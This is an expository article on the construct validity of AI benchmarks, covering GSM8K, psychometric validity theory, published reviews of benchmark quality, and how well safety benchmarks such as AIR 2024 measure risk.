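# Construct validity of AI benchmarks, and whether safety benchmarks track general capability

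## What construct validity means for an AI benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, consisting of a set of items, usually questions or tasks, and a rule for scoring the responses. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and other people treat the scores as summaries of what the model can do and how safely it behaves. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that the scores shape decisions about which models to adopt and what to research next.

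Most benchmarks are named after an abstract property, such as reasoning, knowledge, honesty or harmlessness. Nobody can observe these properties directly, so test builders have to pick something observable to stand for them. Psychologists call the abstract property a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about it. A benchmark can produce precise, repeatable scores and still have poor construct validity.

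If a new model is more capable than the last one and also scores higher on a test of harmlessness, it may have become less harmful, or it may just be better at reading the questions. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these explanations comes from psychological testing, where researchers have argued over the same problem since the 1950s.

### From construct to claim: the case of GSM8K

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, describes how benchmark makers get from an abstract property to a published conclusion. They start with the property, called the construct. They then choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task, which together are called the operationalization. Finally, they use the score to make a claim about the construct.

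GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows the whole chain. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They paid people to write 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models across many benchmarks, reproduces one of the training problems: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The answer is 48 + 24 = 72.

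The usual metric is exact match. A response earns the point if its final number is 72 and nothing otherwise, regardless of its working. Cobbe and colleagues used this rule to label solutions for training a "verifier", a second model that judges answers, and found that some solutions marked correct had reached the right number through flawed reasoning.

Cobbe and colleagues describe the items in GSM8K as grade school math problems, and also as useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. Bean and colleagues record the construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade school mathematics, but ask for more clarity where the interpretation extends from mathematics problems to logical reasoning. That seems right. A score of 90% is strong evidence that a model can solve most problems of this sort, weaker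 evidence that it is good at mathematical reasoning, and much weaker evidence that it is good at reasoning in general.

Some evidence supports the benchmark. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters to write out its solutions before answering, it solved 20.6% of the problems. When they trained it to give only the answer, it solved 5.2%. If the correct answers had come from guesswork or one-step recall, leaving out the steps should have made little difference. So the problems did require several steps, at least for the models of that time.

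The score also reflects skills that have little to do with reasoning, such as arithmetic. Models in 2021 often got simple arithmetic wrong, so Cobbe and colleagues gave theirs a calculator. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tested models without one, so "accuracy on GSM8K" could mean slightly different things in the two papers. Bean and colleagues would prefer to let the model submit an expression such as 48 + 48/2 and have the scorer calculate the result.

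Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names the two ways a test can miss its construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow to cover important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores. GSM8K is far too narrow to support a claim about reasoning in general. It is harder to say whether its demands on reading comprehension are irrelevant, because that depends on the claim. Reading is part of solving word problems, but anyone who uses the benchmark to claim that a model has mathematical ability has to account for the effect of reading on the scores.

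### The kinds of evidence

The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked between 1950 and 1954 on what researchers should establish before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, gave the idea its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Work on AI benchmarks replaces people with models, which is a large change. Construct validation is needed when neither an outside standard nor an agreed body of test content adequately defines what the tester wants to measure.

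In their worked example, scores on some test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who uses X only to predict sweating needs no further evidence. But a researcher who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more results, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat over exams. The ambition explanation becomes less plausible if X also correlates with ratings of tenseness and scores on an established anxiety scale and, equally important, has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims.

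Auditors of AI benchmarks use several kinds of such evidence. They also check for reliability, which any test needs before the other evidence is worth collecting.

*Reliability* is the consistency of scores when the same measurement is repeated. A benchmark is reliable if an evaluator can ask the same models the same questions a week later and get nearly the same results.

*Content evidence* concerns how well the items cover the construct. A "mathematics" benchmark that contains only arithmetic word problems has weak content evidence because it omits geometry and proofs.

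*Criterion evidence* is about how the score relates to relevant behaviour measured outside the benchmark. A coding benchmark has this evidence if models with higher scores also write more code that programmers keep.

*Convergent evidence* is agreement between tests meant to measure the same construct. Two honesty benchmarks from different teams, with different question formats, should rank models in roughly the same order.

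*Discriminant evidence* is evidence that tests meant to measure different constructs give different results. For example, a social bias benchmark should not just rank models in the same order as a mathematics test.

The last two come from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They also pointed out that a correlation can be too high. If a test correlates strongly with tests of something else, it may not measure a separate construct. The classic example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Campbell and Fiske compared three of its subtests with three subtests of ordinary mental alertness. The social intelligence subtests correlated with one another at between .23 and .31, and with the mental alertness subtests at between .29 and .48. These results gave no reason to treat social intelligence, as the test measured it,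 as a separate ability. The same suspicion applies to safety benchmarks, which may mostly measure general capability.

Campbell and Fiske also warned that agreement between tests can come from a shared format. They cite an early study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at .63, presumably because raters who liked a teacher marked everything up. This is a method effect, and two multiple-choice benchmarks might agree for a similar reason if some models are better at multiple choice. Agreement is more convincing when the methods differ, so Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones.

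All this assumes a trustworthy measure to compare a new test with, which AI mostly lacks. Desai and colleagues note that few benchmarks, if any, have been through construct validation, so a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks may mean that one is bad, that both are, or that their makers mean different things by reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl would have worried less about this than one might expect, because a field can start from weak measures and improve them, though it needs theory at some point. People first checked thermometers against the feeling of warmth, a very poor standard, and thermometers later replaced it because their readings were more consistent with one another and with physical theory.

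### How a reliable test can be invalid

A model that saw every GSM8K test problem and its answer during training, and can do nothing except recall them, would score 100% on the test. Its results would also be highly consistent. It would score 100% again the next day, and if an evaluator split the problems into two halves, its scores on the halves would match.

The evaluator now changes 48 friends to 46 in a test problem built like the one about Natalia. The correct answer becomes 69, but the model still answers 72. The score was an excellent measure of whether the model recalls the test set but worthless as a measure of mathematical reasoning, and repeating the original test would never have revealed this.

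Real models fall somewhere between pure recall and pure calculation. Bean and colleagues cite work in which models did significantly worse on newly written GSM8K-style problems. They take this as a likely sign of contamination, which means that test items were in the training data. Decades earlier, Messick described a similar problem in human testing, where people who already know a passage well get scores that are too high on a reading test that uses it.

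### What the word "valid" applies to

Psychologists have never fully agreed on what validity is a property of. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and the world, regardless of how anyone uses the results, and correlations are at best evidence for it. GSM8K would be a valid test of mathematical reasoning ability if language models had that ability and having more of it caused a model to solve more problems correctly.

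Messick places validity in the meaning of the scores and in the actions that people base on them. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this into a procedure in which evaluators write out the inferences that lead from the responses to the conclusion and check whether each is plausible. More ambitious conclusions need more support. On this view, validity belongs to a particular reading of a GSM8K score rather than to GSM8K itself, so "this model can do school arithmetic" may be a valid reading when "this model can reason" is not. This is also the official position in American testing. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint rulebook of the country's associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), ties validity to particular interpretations for particular uses.

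The two views differ on composite scores. Some safety leaderboards average several tests, say of refusal, bias and toxic language, into one number. If no single attribute underlies that average, Borsboom and colleagues would conclude that it measures nothing. Kane could accept it for a modest purpose, such as a rough first screening of models, as long as nobody draws stronger conclusions from it.

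The causal view requires knowing whether "harmlessness" is one thing inside a model or a label for many unrelated habits, which is very hard to establish for language models. The interpretive view risks covering too much. Messick counts the social consequences of testing as part of validity, but Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this makes "validity" refer to two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. For example, a benchmark could measure refusal accurately and still be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

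In practice, auditors draw on both views. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, start from the causal requirement that the attribute must exist. They then treat the benchmark score as data that supports a claim only through a warrant, the assumption that a single construct drives the responses. They test that assumption with item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict each answer from a hidden trait and the item's difficulty. For most published claims, the choice between the views matters less than the theoretical dispute suggests. For example, if a developer announces that a model has become more honest, both views require some evidence that the change in score came from honesty.

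### Capability, safety and dangerous capability

How much a piece of evidence matters depends on what a test's makers say the test measures. A capability benchmark, such as GSM8K, measures what a model can do. A safety benchmark is one its makers present as measuring a safety property, such as refusal of harmful requests, honesty or absence of bias. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something hazardous, such as break into a computer network.

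Whether a test is a safety benchmark or a dangerous-capability test depends on how it is scored as well as on its items. For example, a request for help breaking into a company's network belongs to a safety benchmark if the scorer gives the point for declining. The same request belongs to a dangerous-capability test, where a high score is a cause for concern, if the scorer gives the point for a plan that would work.

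A dangerous-capability test can correlate strongly with general capability and still be valid, because the construct it measures is an ability. Breaking into a network takes programming, planning and technical knowledge, and models that are better at these things in general should be better at misusing them. A test of hacking skill on which weak models did as well as strong ones would be suspect. The correlation undermines only the claim that the test reveals a hazard that ordinary capability benchmarks cannot predict.

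Safety benchmarks are different because their makers usually claim to measure something other than ability. A model can be very capable but dishonest, or weak but harmless. If an honesty test ranks models in nearly the same order as mathematics and coding tests do, that at least needs explaining. The explanation may be innocent, since safety properties and capabilities can improve together.

The line between capability and safety benchmarks is not always clear. Desai and colleagues sorted 56 benchmarks into 17 for capability and 39 for safety, and had to create the label "safety detection" for tests of whether a model can recognise unsafe content. One such test's developers describe its construct as "safety discrimination capabilities". Recognising unsafe content is a skill, and more capable models are probably better at it.

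### Comparing rankings

Most of the audits that compare benchmarks across models rely on Spearman's rank correlation. It measures how far two tests put the same models in the same order. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 1 | 85 | 2 |
| B | 81 | 2 | 88 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| D | 45 | 4 | 52 | 4 |

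The calculation uses only the ranks. A and B each move one place between the two tests, and C and D stay where they are. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. When there are no ties, the coefficient for *n* models is 1 minus 6 times that sum, divided by *n*(*n*² − 1). With four models this is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and a value near 0 means that a model's place on one test is little help in predicting its place on the other.

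Because only the order counts, model A could move from 92 to 99 on the capability test without changing the result. This helps when two benchmarks use different scales. But when a benchmark is saturated, with all the models scoring between 97 and 99, one or two lucky answers can rearrange the ranking. If the safety column listed the percentage of harmful responses, so that lower was better, the same behaviour would give a correlation of −0.8. Comparisons between safety and capability are therefore easiest to read when higher always means safer.

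Four models are also far too few. They can finish in 24 different orders, and four of those orders give a coefficient of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a result this strong one time in six. Desai and colleagues used 53 models, but that number somewhat overstates how much independent evidence they had, because the models came from 31 families and models in the same family tend to score alike. They therefore estimated the uncertainty of their correlations by resampling whole families instead of single models.

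## Expert reviews of language model benchmarks in general

The easiest way to audit a benchmark is to read the paper that introduced it. An expert can check whether the makers defined their construct, where the items came from, and whether anyone estimated the uncertainty in the scores, without running a model.

In an early version of this criticism, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that researchers were treating a few popular benchmarks as measures of general progress in AI, and that these benchmarks lacked the construct validity to support that use. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, published the same year by Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, examined four benchmarks meant to measure stereotyping and found that their makers often did not say clearly what they were measuring.

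Close criticism of a few well-known tests cannot show how common the problems are. Bean and colleagues tried to count them in their 2025 review of 445 benchmark papers. Raji is a co-author of the review, which builds on the definition of a benchmark in her 2021 paper.

### From 46,114 papers to 445

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three on natural language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). A keyword search left 2,189 papers with "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. Many of these only reported benchmark results for new techniques, so the team used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen the titles and abstracts. It removed 1,251 papers that did not seem to introduce a benchmark, 92 that needed something other than text and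 images, and 324 that were mainly about something else. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445.

To check the screening, the team sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand and found that nine belonged in the review. The model had kept eight of those nine, plus two that did not belong. This suggests that the screening missed about one relevant paper in nine, though nine papers is a small sample. The keyword search must have missed some as well, since it excluded any paper that called its test a "dataset" and never used the word "benchmark".

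For each paper, one main reviewer filled in a long questionnaire about the construct, tasks, scoring and claims, which form the same chain as in the GSM8K example. A second reviewer converted the answers into choices from a fixed list, and the main reviewer checked the result.

### What the reviewers found

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined their construct. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the construct has many competing definitions or no clear one. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks, which often target contested constructs such as harmlessness. A contested definition is a smaller fault than a missing one, because benchmark makers can say which meaning of "reasoning" they have adopted even though they cannot settle what the word means.

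The construct was a composite in 61.2% of cases. "Agentic capabilities", for example, might cover recognising what the user wants and producing output in the right structure. For composite constructs, 261 papers measured the parts separately and only 46 did not.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a question in plain English. At least 40.7% used some constructed tasks, for example reading an invented conversation and answering questions about what each speaker believes. Others fell in between, using exam-style questions or real shopping requests on a mock website.

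Convenience sampling means taking whatever items are readily available. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it exclusively and another 27.0% combined it with other methods, for a total of 39.3%. Their recommendations mention only the 27.0%, so citing that number as the total would understate the practice by almost a third. As an example of the risk, they cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

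The figure for reused material also changes between the results and the recommendations. In the results, 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from existing benchmarks, and 38.2% draw on human exams and other existing sources. The recommendations give 38.2% as the share that reuse either benchmarks or exams, but the combined share must be at least 42.6%. Bean and colleagues repeat the error in their public summary.

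Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Another model judged the responses in 17.1% of benchmarks, and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so the rest gave readers no statistical basis for judging whether a difference between models was due to chance. The public summary describes the 16.0% as papers with statistical tests, but the category includes papers that only reported uncertainty, so the share that ran tests may be lower.

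Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. Fewer compared their results with another benchmark for a similar construct (35.2%), a human baseline (32.4%) or a more realistic setting (31.2%).

That last figure is much weaker evidence than it appears, because it combines 119 papers whose benchmark the reviewers considered realistic in itself with only 23 that made a comparison, according to the counts in the appendix. The annotations that Bean and colleagues released on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face list Latxa among the 119. Latxa is a set of multiple-choice questions in Basque, including some from public examinations. Only the 23 papers that made a comparison, about 5% of the sample, offer anything that could count as criterion evidence. This is probably the most worrying number in the review, and it does not appear in the main text.

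The reviewers also judged that 435 papers kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions and that 18 did not. The review therefore provides little support for the idea that benchmark papers routinely claim more than they defined. However, a paper that defines its construct as "reasoning" and then claims to have measured reasoning passes this check even if its items are all logic puzzles.

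### How far to trust the coding

The appendix to Bean and colleagues' review contains the information needed to test how reliable the review is. They gave 46 randomly chosen papers to two reviewers each and recorded how often the two reviewers agreed.

Raw agreement overstates reliability, because two people who guess on a yes/no question will agree half the time. A kappa coefficient corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Bean and colleagues used the Brennan–Prediger version, which assumes that guessers pick every option equally often. If *P* is the observed agreement and *k* is the number of options, kappa is (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*). Agreement of 80% on a yes/no question therefore gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6.

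Across 30 questions, the mean kappa was .524 and mean raw agreement was 68.1%. Bean and colleagues call this moderate consistency and conclude that the coding is reliable overall. "Moderate" is a fair description of the average, but kappa varies widely between questions, and several of the most quotable findings rest on questions with some of the lowest values.

| Question | Main finding | Agreement | Kappa |
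|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define its construct? | 78.2% do | 53.7% | .073 |
| How did the makers choose the items? | 39.3% by convenience, at least in part | 37.8% | .122 |
| How realistic are the tasks? | Under 10% are complete real tasks | 31.7% | .146 |
| Do the makers address validity? | 53.4% do | 53.7% | .305 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions are | 48.8% | .317 |
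| What is the scoring method? | 81.3% use exact matching, at least in part | 55.4% | .512 |
| Do the makers use statistics to compare results? | 16.0% do | Not reported | Not reported |

For questions where a reviewer could tick several answers, the agreement column gives the average overlap between the two sets of ticks. To calculate kappa for these questions, Bean and colleagues counted any overlap above 0.3 as agreement. Even with this lenient threshold, kappa was only .122 for the question about how the makers chose their items.

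The figure of 78.2% for papers with a definition is the least reliable. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 53.7% of the papers, less than the roughly 66% expected if each had said yes at random for 78% of them. The agreement rate is consistent with 22 agreements in 41 papers, a sample so small that the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but the 78.2% is still too uncertain to rely on heavily.

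The annotations help to explain how experts could disagree so often. In WebShop, a model shops on a mock website. Its reviewer recorded that the paper does not define its construct, but then summarised something very close to a definition: understanding natural-language instructions and acting on them in a realistic web environment. IELM tests whether models can extract facts from text. Its reviewer recorded that the paper does define its construct, but the "definition" they copied out is a sentence announcing the new benchmark. Both readings are defensible because the question "Is the targeted phenomenon explicitly defined?" leaves too much room for judgement.

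A high kappa can also mislead. Kappa was .854, among the highest in the review, for the question about whether the claims fit the definition. Reviewers answered yes for 96% of papers and agreed with each other 93% of the time, but two people who said yes that often without reading the papers would agree about 92% of the time. The reviewers may have been careful, but the double-coded papers had too few negative answers to show whether two reviewers would identify the same papers as failing.

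The appendix gives no agreement figure for the finding that 16.0% of the papers used statistics. The finding is still among the more reliable ones, because error bars are easier to recognise than definitions. The counts for some questions add up to 455, ten more than the number of papers. Bean and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is too small to matter.

The choice of papers matters more. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that, because they covered only leading conferences, they may have missed influential benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and others from specialist venues. Only 33 of the papers had authors exclusively from industry. The sample also stops in 2024, so it omits benchmarks from the last two years. The percentages therefore describe academic benchmark papers up to 2024 and may not hold for the tests in a developer's latest release announcement.

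### Good papers and valid scores

Even if the reviewers had coded every paper perfectly, they would only have measured how people design benchmarks and write about them. Validity also depends on what produces the scores, which reviewers cannot determine from reading a paper.

A good example from the annotations is RoTBench, which tests whether models still pick the right software tool after someone has garbled the tools' names. The reviewer saw a serious problem. If a tool's name refers to GPS coordinates but its description is about weather, it is unclear what a sensible model should do, so consistent behaviour is not necessarily a sign of robustness. The reviewer wrote in a free-text note that this "casts doubt on the construct validity" of the test, but recorded in the fixed-choice columns that both the task and the metric could plausibly measure the construct. The statistics come from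 those columns, so they don't reflect the reviewer's most important observation.

The 53.4% of papers with evidence of validity are also a very mixed group. The reviewers asked whether a benchmark's makers directly address its validity, and they counted both strong and weak answers as a yes. WebShop showed that models trained on its mock website could handle similar tasks on Amazon and eBay, which is real evidence. For gCOG, a test of reasoning about grids of coloured letters, the supporting quotation is a general statement that benchmarks of this type provide a good testbed. The share of papers with evidence that would have satisfied Cronbach and Meehl must be much smaller than 53.4%.

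A benchmark can also get a poor review and still measure something well. C-Eval consists of multiple-choice questions from Chinese school, university and professional exams. Its reviewer found no definition of the construct and no discussion of validity, but the scores may still be a good measure of how much exam material a model knows.

For this reason, Bean and colleagues go too far when they write in their public summary that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". Their review supports a different but still serious criticism, that many benchmark makers have not given readers good reason to believe the scores measure what matters.

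The review is even less informative about safety, because it does not show whether alignment benchmarks are better or worse made than the rest. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 papers, against 18.5% for reasoning. Apart from the general remark about contested definitions, Bean and colleagues publish no results split by construct, in the main text or the appendix. Anyone could calculate the split, because the annotations record a category for every paper, but percentages based on about 36 papers would have a margin of error of around 16 points either way, before allowing for disagreements between reviewers.

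Even the alignment label is questionable. One paper in that category has language models negotiate with one another and scores, among other things, whether their offers match their private notes and whether they keep to a word limit. The reviewer complained that the title is about agency, the motivation is mainly alignment, and the tasks also involve negotiating skill and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe). A safety score from this test would partly measure how well models follow instructions, which makes a link with general capability likely.

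### BetterBench and the Joint Research Centre

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 best practices covering a benchmark's whole life cycle, including its design, implementation and documentation, and assessed 24 benchmarks against them. They found large differences in quality and significant problems in commonly used benchmarks. Most of the 24 did not report the statistical significance of their results, and most did not make their results easy to replicate.

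The two reviews address somewhat different questions. Many of the practices that Reuel and colleagues reward in *BetterBench* concern usability, and a benchmark could have excellent documentation and code that anyone can run while measuring the wrong thing. The easy replication that *BetterBench* rewards is still useful, because nobody can test a benchmark's validity further if they cannot run it.

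Reuel and colleagues assessed whole benchmarks against a list of practices, while Bean and colleagues coded conference papers. The two reviews overlap on statistics, where both concluded that most benchmark makers compare models without checking whether the differences are larger than chance. This agreement matters more because the teams used different methods, and it partly makes up for the missing reliability data behind the 16.0% figure.

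The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which provides the Commission with scientific advice, has published a review that brings together existing criticism of AI evaluation. It does not score individual benchmarks, so it gives no percentages to compare with the other reviews. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, summarise its concerns as construct validity, incentives and gaming. Bean and colleagues also cover construct validity, but incentives are largely missing from their review because it codes papers one at a time, and a benchmark can be sound when published and deteriorate once developers start competing on it. They do warn in their advice that techniques developed to improve scores on a popular benchmark gradually become specialised for that benchmark.

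### The eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations based on their findings, each with a short checklist. They want benchmark makers to consult the checklists early in the design and publish the completed versions as an appendix, explaining any items they skipped.

Benchmark makers should first define the construct precisely, say what the benchmark leaves out and measure any components separately. If there is no agreed definition, they can at least say what does not count, such as repeating a memorised answer in a test of reasoning.

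Benchmark makers should then measure only the construct, which is much harder. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a specific output format, and a model that can solve the problem may still get the format wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately or allowing retries. If the questions require world knowledge that the benchmark is not supposed to measure, makers should test that knowledge first and adjust the scores.

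The items should represent the whole range of tasks that the construct covers. Benchmark makers should describe that range and sample from it, at random or by category. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. A small set chosen in this way can support stronger claims than a large set that wasn't. Makers should also include several wordings of the same question. Human exams rarely need this, but language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing. Makers who reuse an older dataset should say so, discuss its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions. To prepare for contamination, all makers should test for it and hold some items back.

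The checklist's statistical recommendations for benchmark makers are to justify the number of items and report the uncertainty of the main scores. When people rate the responses, the recommendations also include reporting who the raters were and how much they differed, because averaging can hide real disagreement. This is especially relevant to bias benchmarks, since ideas of what is harmful vary between cultures.

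The remaining recommendations are to analyse the errors and to justify the benchmark's validity explicitly. Error analysis is perhaps the most useful item on the list for the effort it takes. It can show whether models fail a reasoning test because they reason badly, which supports the test, or because they misread the instructions, in which case the makers need to change it.

This is sensible advice, and following it would have prevented many of the faults in the 445 papers. These faults are common enough that Bean's own earlier benchmark, LINGOLY, has two of them. LINGOLY is a set of linguistics puzzles with a clear definition of reasoning and a clever check for memorised answers, which has models attempt the questions without the information needed to solve them. But the reviewer recorded that it used a convenience sample and gave no uncertainty estimates for the models' scores.

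But the checklist mostly covers design and explanation. Makers have to justify a benchmark's relevance to real applications, but they don't have to compare its scores with how models behave in those applications. They also don't have to check whether the scores just follow general capability across models, although the advice to control for unrelated skills comes close to requiring this. A safety benchmark could therefore satisfy the whole checklist and still rank models in the same order as a mathematics test.

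It is hard to say how much difference the recommendations have made. The review appeared in 2025 and covers papers up to 2024, so its percentages are at best a baseline. Ulurmak and Kurban, whose literature search ran into the summer of 2026, still rely on the 16% figure for statistical practice, which was already old by then. Making new benchmarks does not by itself solve the problem. In a 2026 analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, 42.9% of those less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. To find out whether the checklist has improved anything, someone would need to code the benchmark papers of 2026 with the same questionnaire, preferably with two reviewers per paper and a stricter rule for what counts as a definition.

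## Expert reviews of safety benchmarks

Bean and colleagues' review included too few alignment papers to show whether safety benchmarks have problems of their own. Other researchers have reviewed safety benchmarks separately and raised questions that hardly matter for a mathematics test, such as how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### What the open datasets contain

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) catalogues 144 open text datasets, dating from June 2018 to December 2024, for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. A keyword search would have missed many of them, because a dataset of toxic conversations, for example, may never mention "safety". The team instead put a first list of 44 online, added 51 that other people suggested, and found the last 49 by following references.

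In this catalogue, "safety" covers a broad range of topics. Of the datasets, 53 each address several kinds of harm, 33 address social bias, 25 address a single narrow problem such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and 23 address ethical and social values. The other 10 include material for training chat moderation systems.

The creators wrote about half of the datasets by hand. Another 26 datasets come from templates. HolisticBias, for example, combines 26 sentence templates with around 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases, so the cases are much less varied than the total suggests. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 contain only items written by a language model, usually a version of GPT-3.5. Very few of the 144 datasets contain real messages from people to a chatbot, and 113 are only in English.

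In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets took some or all of their items from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign of maturity. But this reuse also makes agreement between safety tests harder to interpret, because two tests that share many items will tend to rank models alike even if the items are poor.

Developers use only a small fraction of these datasets when they release models, and their choices vary widely from one developer to the next. This makes it hard to compare safety results across developers, and it lets them pick tests on which their models do well.

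### A review of 210 benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, studied how benchmark makers define and score safety. They searched preprints and papers from machine learning, language and fairness conferences for titles or abstracts containing "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They removed irrelevant papers by hand and coded the rest in batches. After 160 benchmarks they stopped finding new kinds of problem, and they continued to 210 to make sure.

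This is a sensible way to find out which problems exist, but it is less reliable for estimating how common they are, because the 210 benchmarks may not be representative. The coding is also hard to assess, because Yu and colleagues do not report how often coders agreed. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result, and a checker who can see the first answer may be inclined to accept it. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements.

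| Finding | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ready-made test data | 186 | 89% |
| Only known risks with predefined tests | 170 | 81% |
| Pass/fail rate as the main or only metric | 166 | 79% |
| Single question and answer, with no further interaction | 143 | 68% |
| Definitions or measures based on an outside framework or standard | 79 | 38% |
| Explicit statement of which risks the benchmark leaves out | 72 | 34% |
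| Distinction between levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Principled justification for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it, and they emphasize the 81%. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of a familiar risk, such as new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Only seven deal with risks that safety testers have overlooked or nobody foresaw.

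That is a fair criticism of the field as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the validity of any one test. A benchmark of known jailbreaks can measure resistance to those jailbreaks very well, but it is a mistake to read a high score as evidence that the model is safe in general. The figures on severity are more worrying because they affect what a score means even for the risks a benchmark covers.

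### Why a pass rate is not a measure of risk

Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be, and a pass rate measures neither. If a model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark, it fails on 5% of the prompts that the benchmark's makers happened to choose. To estimate the probability of harm, an evaluator would also need to know how often real users send such prompts, how similar those prompts are to the ones in the test, and whether anyone acts on the answers. The pass rate also doesn't reflect severity, because an insulting joke and a working recipe for a poison can each count as one failure.

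The failure rate depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Ulurmak and Kurban distinguish success per attempt from success over a series of attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Yu and colleagues show how to repair part of this with AIR 2024, a benchmark whose risk categories come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Another model, GPT-4o, scores each response as 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer or 1 for a refusal. The benchmark's main metric is the refusal rate, the share of responses that score 1. Yu and colleagues subtract this from 1 to get a failure rate, then multiply it by how common each category is in WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the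 results are:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

For sexual content, the calculation is (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115, or 1,150 in 100,000. The failure rate is about nine times as high as for self-harm, but the expected number of failures is about 1,000 times as high because sexual requests are much more common. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence, which wrongly makes violence look like the larger exposure.

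Yu and colleagues say the adjustment leaves the ranking of models unchanged. This is true within one category, because the adjustment multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when the categories are added together. Of the 20 models in their appendix, Claude 3 Opus ranks third on a plain average of the four refusal rates but fifth on total expected failures, because it refuses fewer sexual requests than Llama 3 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

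The adjustment also relies on some generous assumptions. It assumes that the failure rate on AIR 2024's prompts, most of which a language model wrote, also holds for real people's requests in the same category. It also assumes that WildChat's users are typical, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. The adjusted figures still don't account for severity, although one bad answer about self-harm could easily matter more than a thousand sexual stories.

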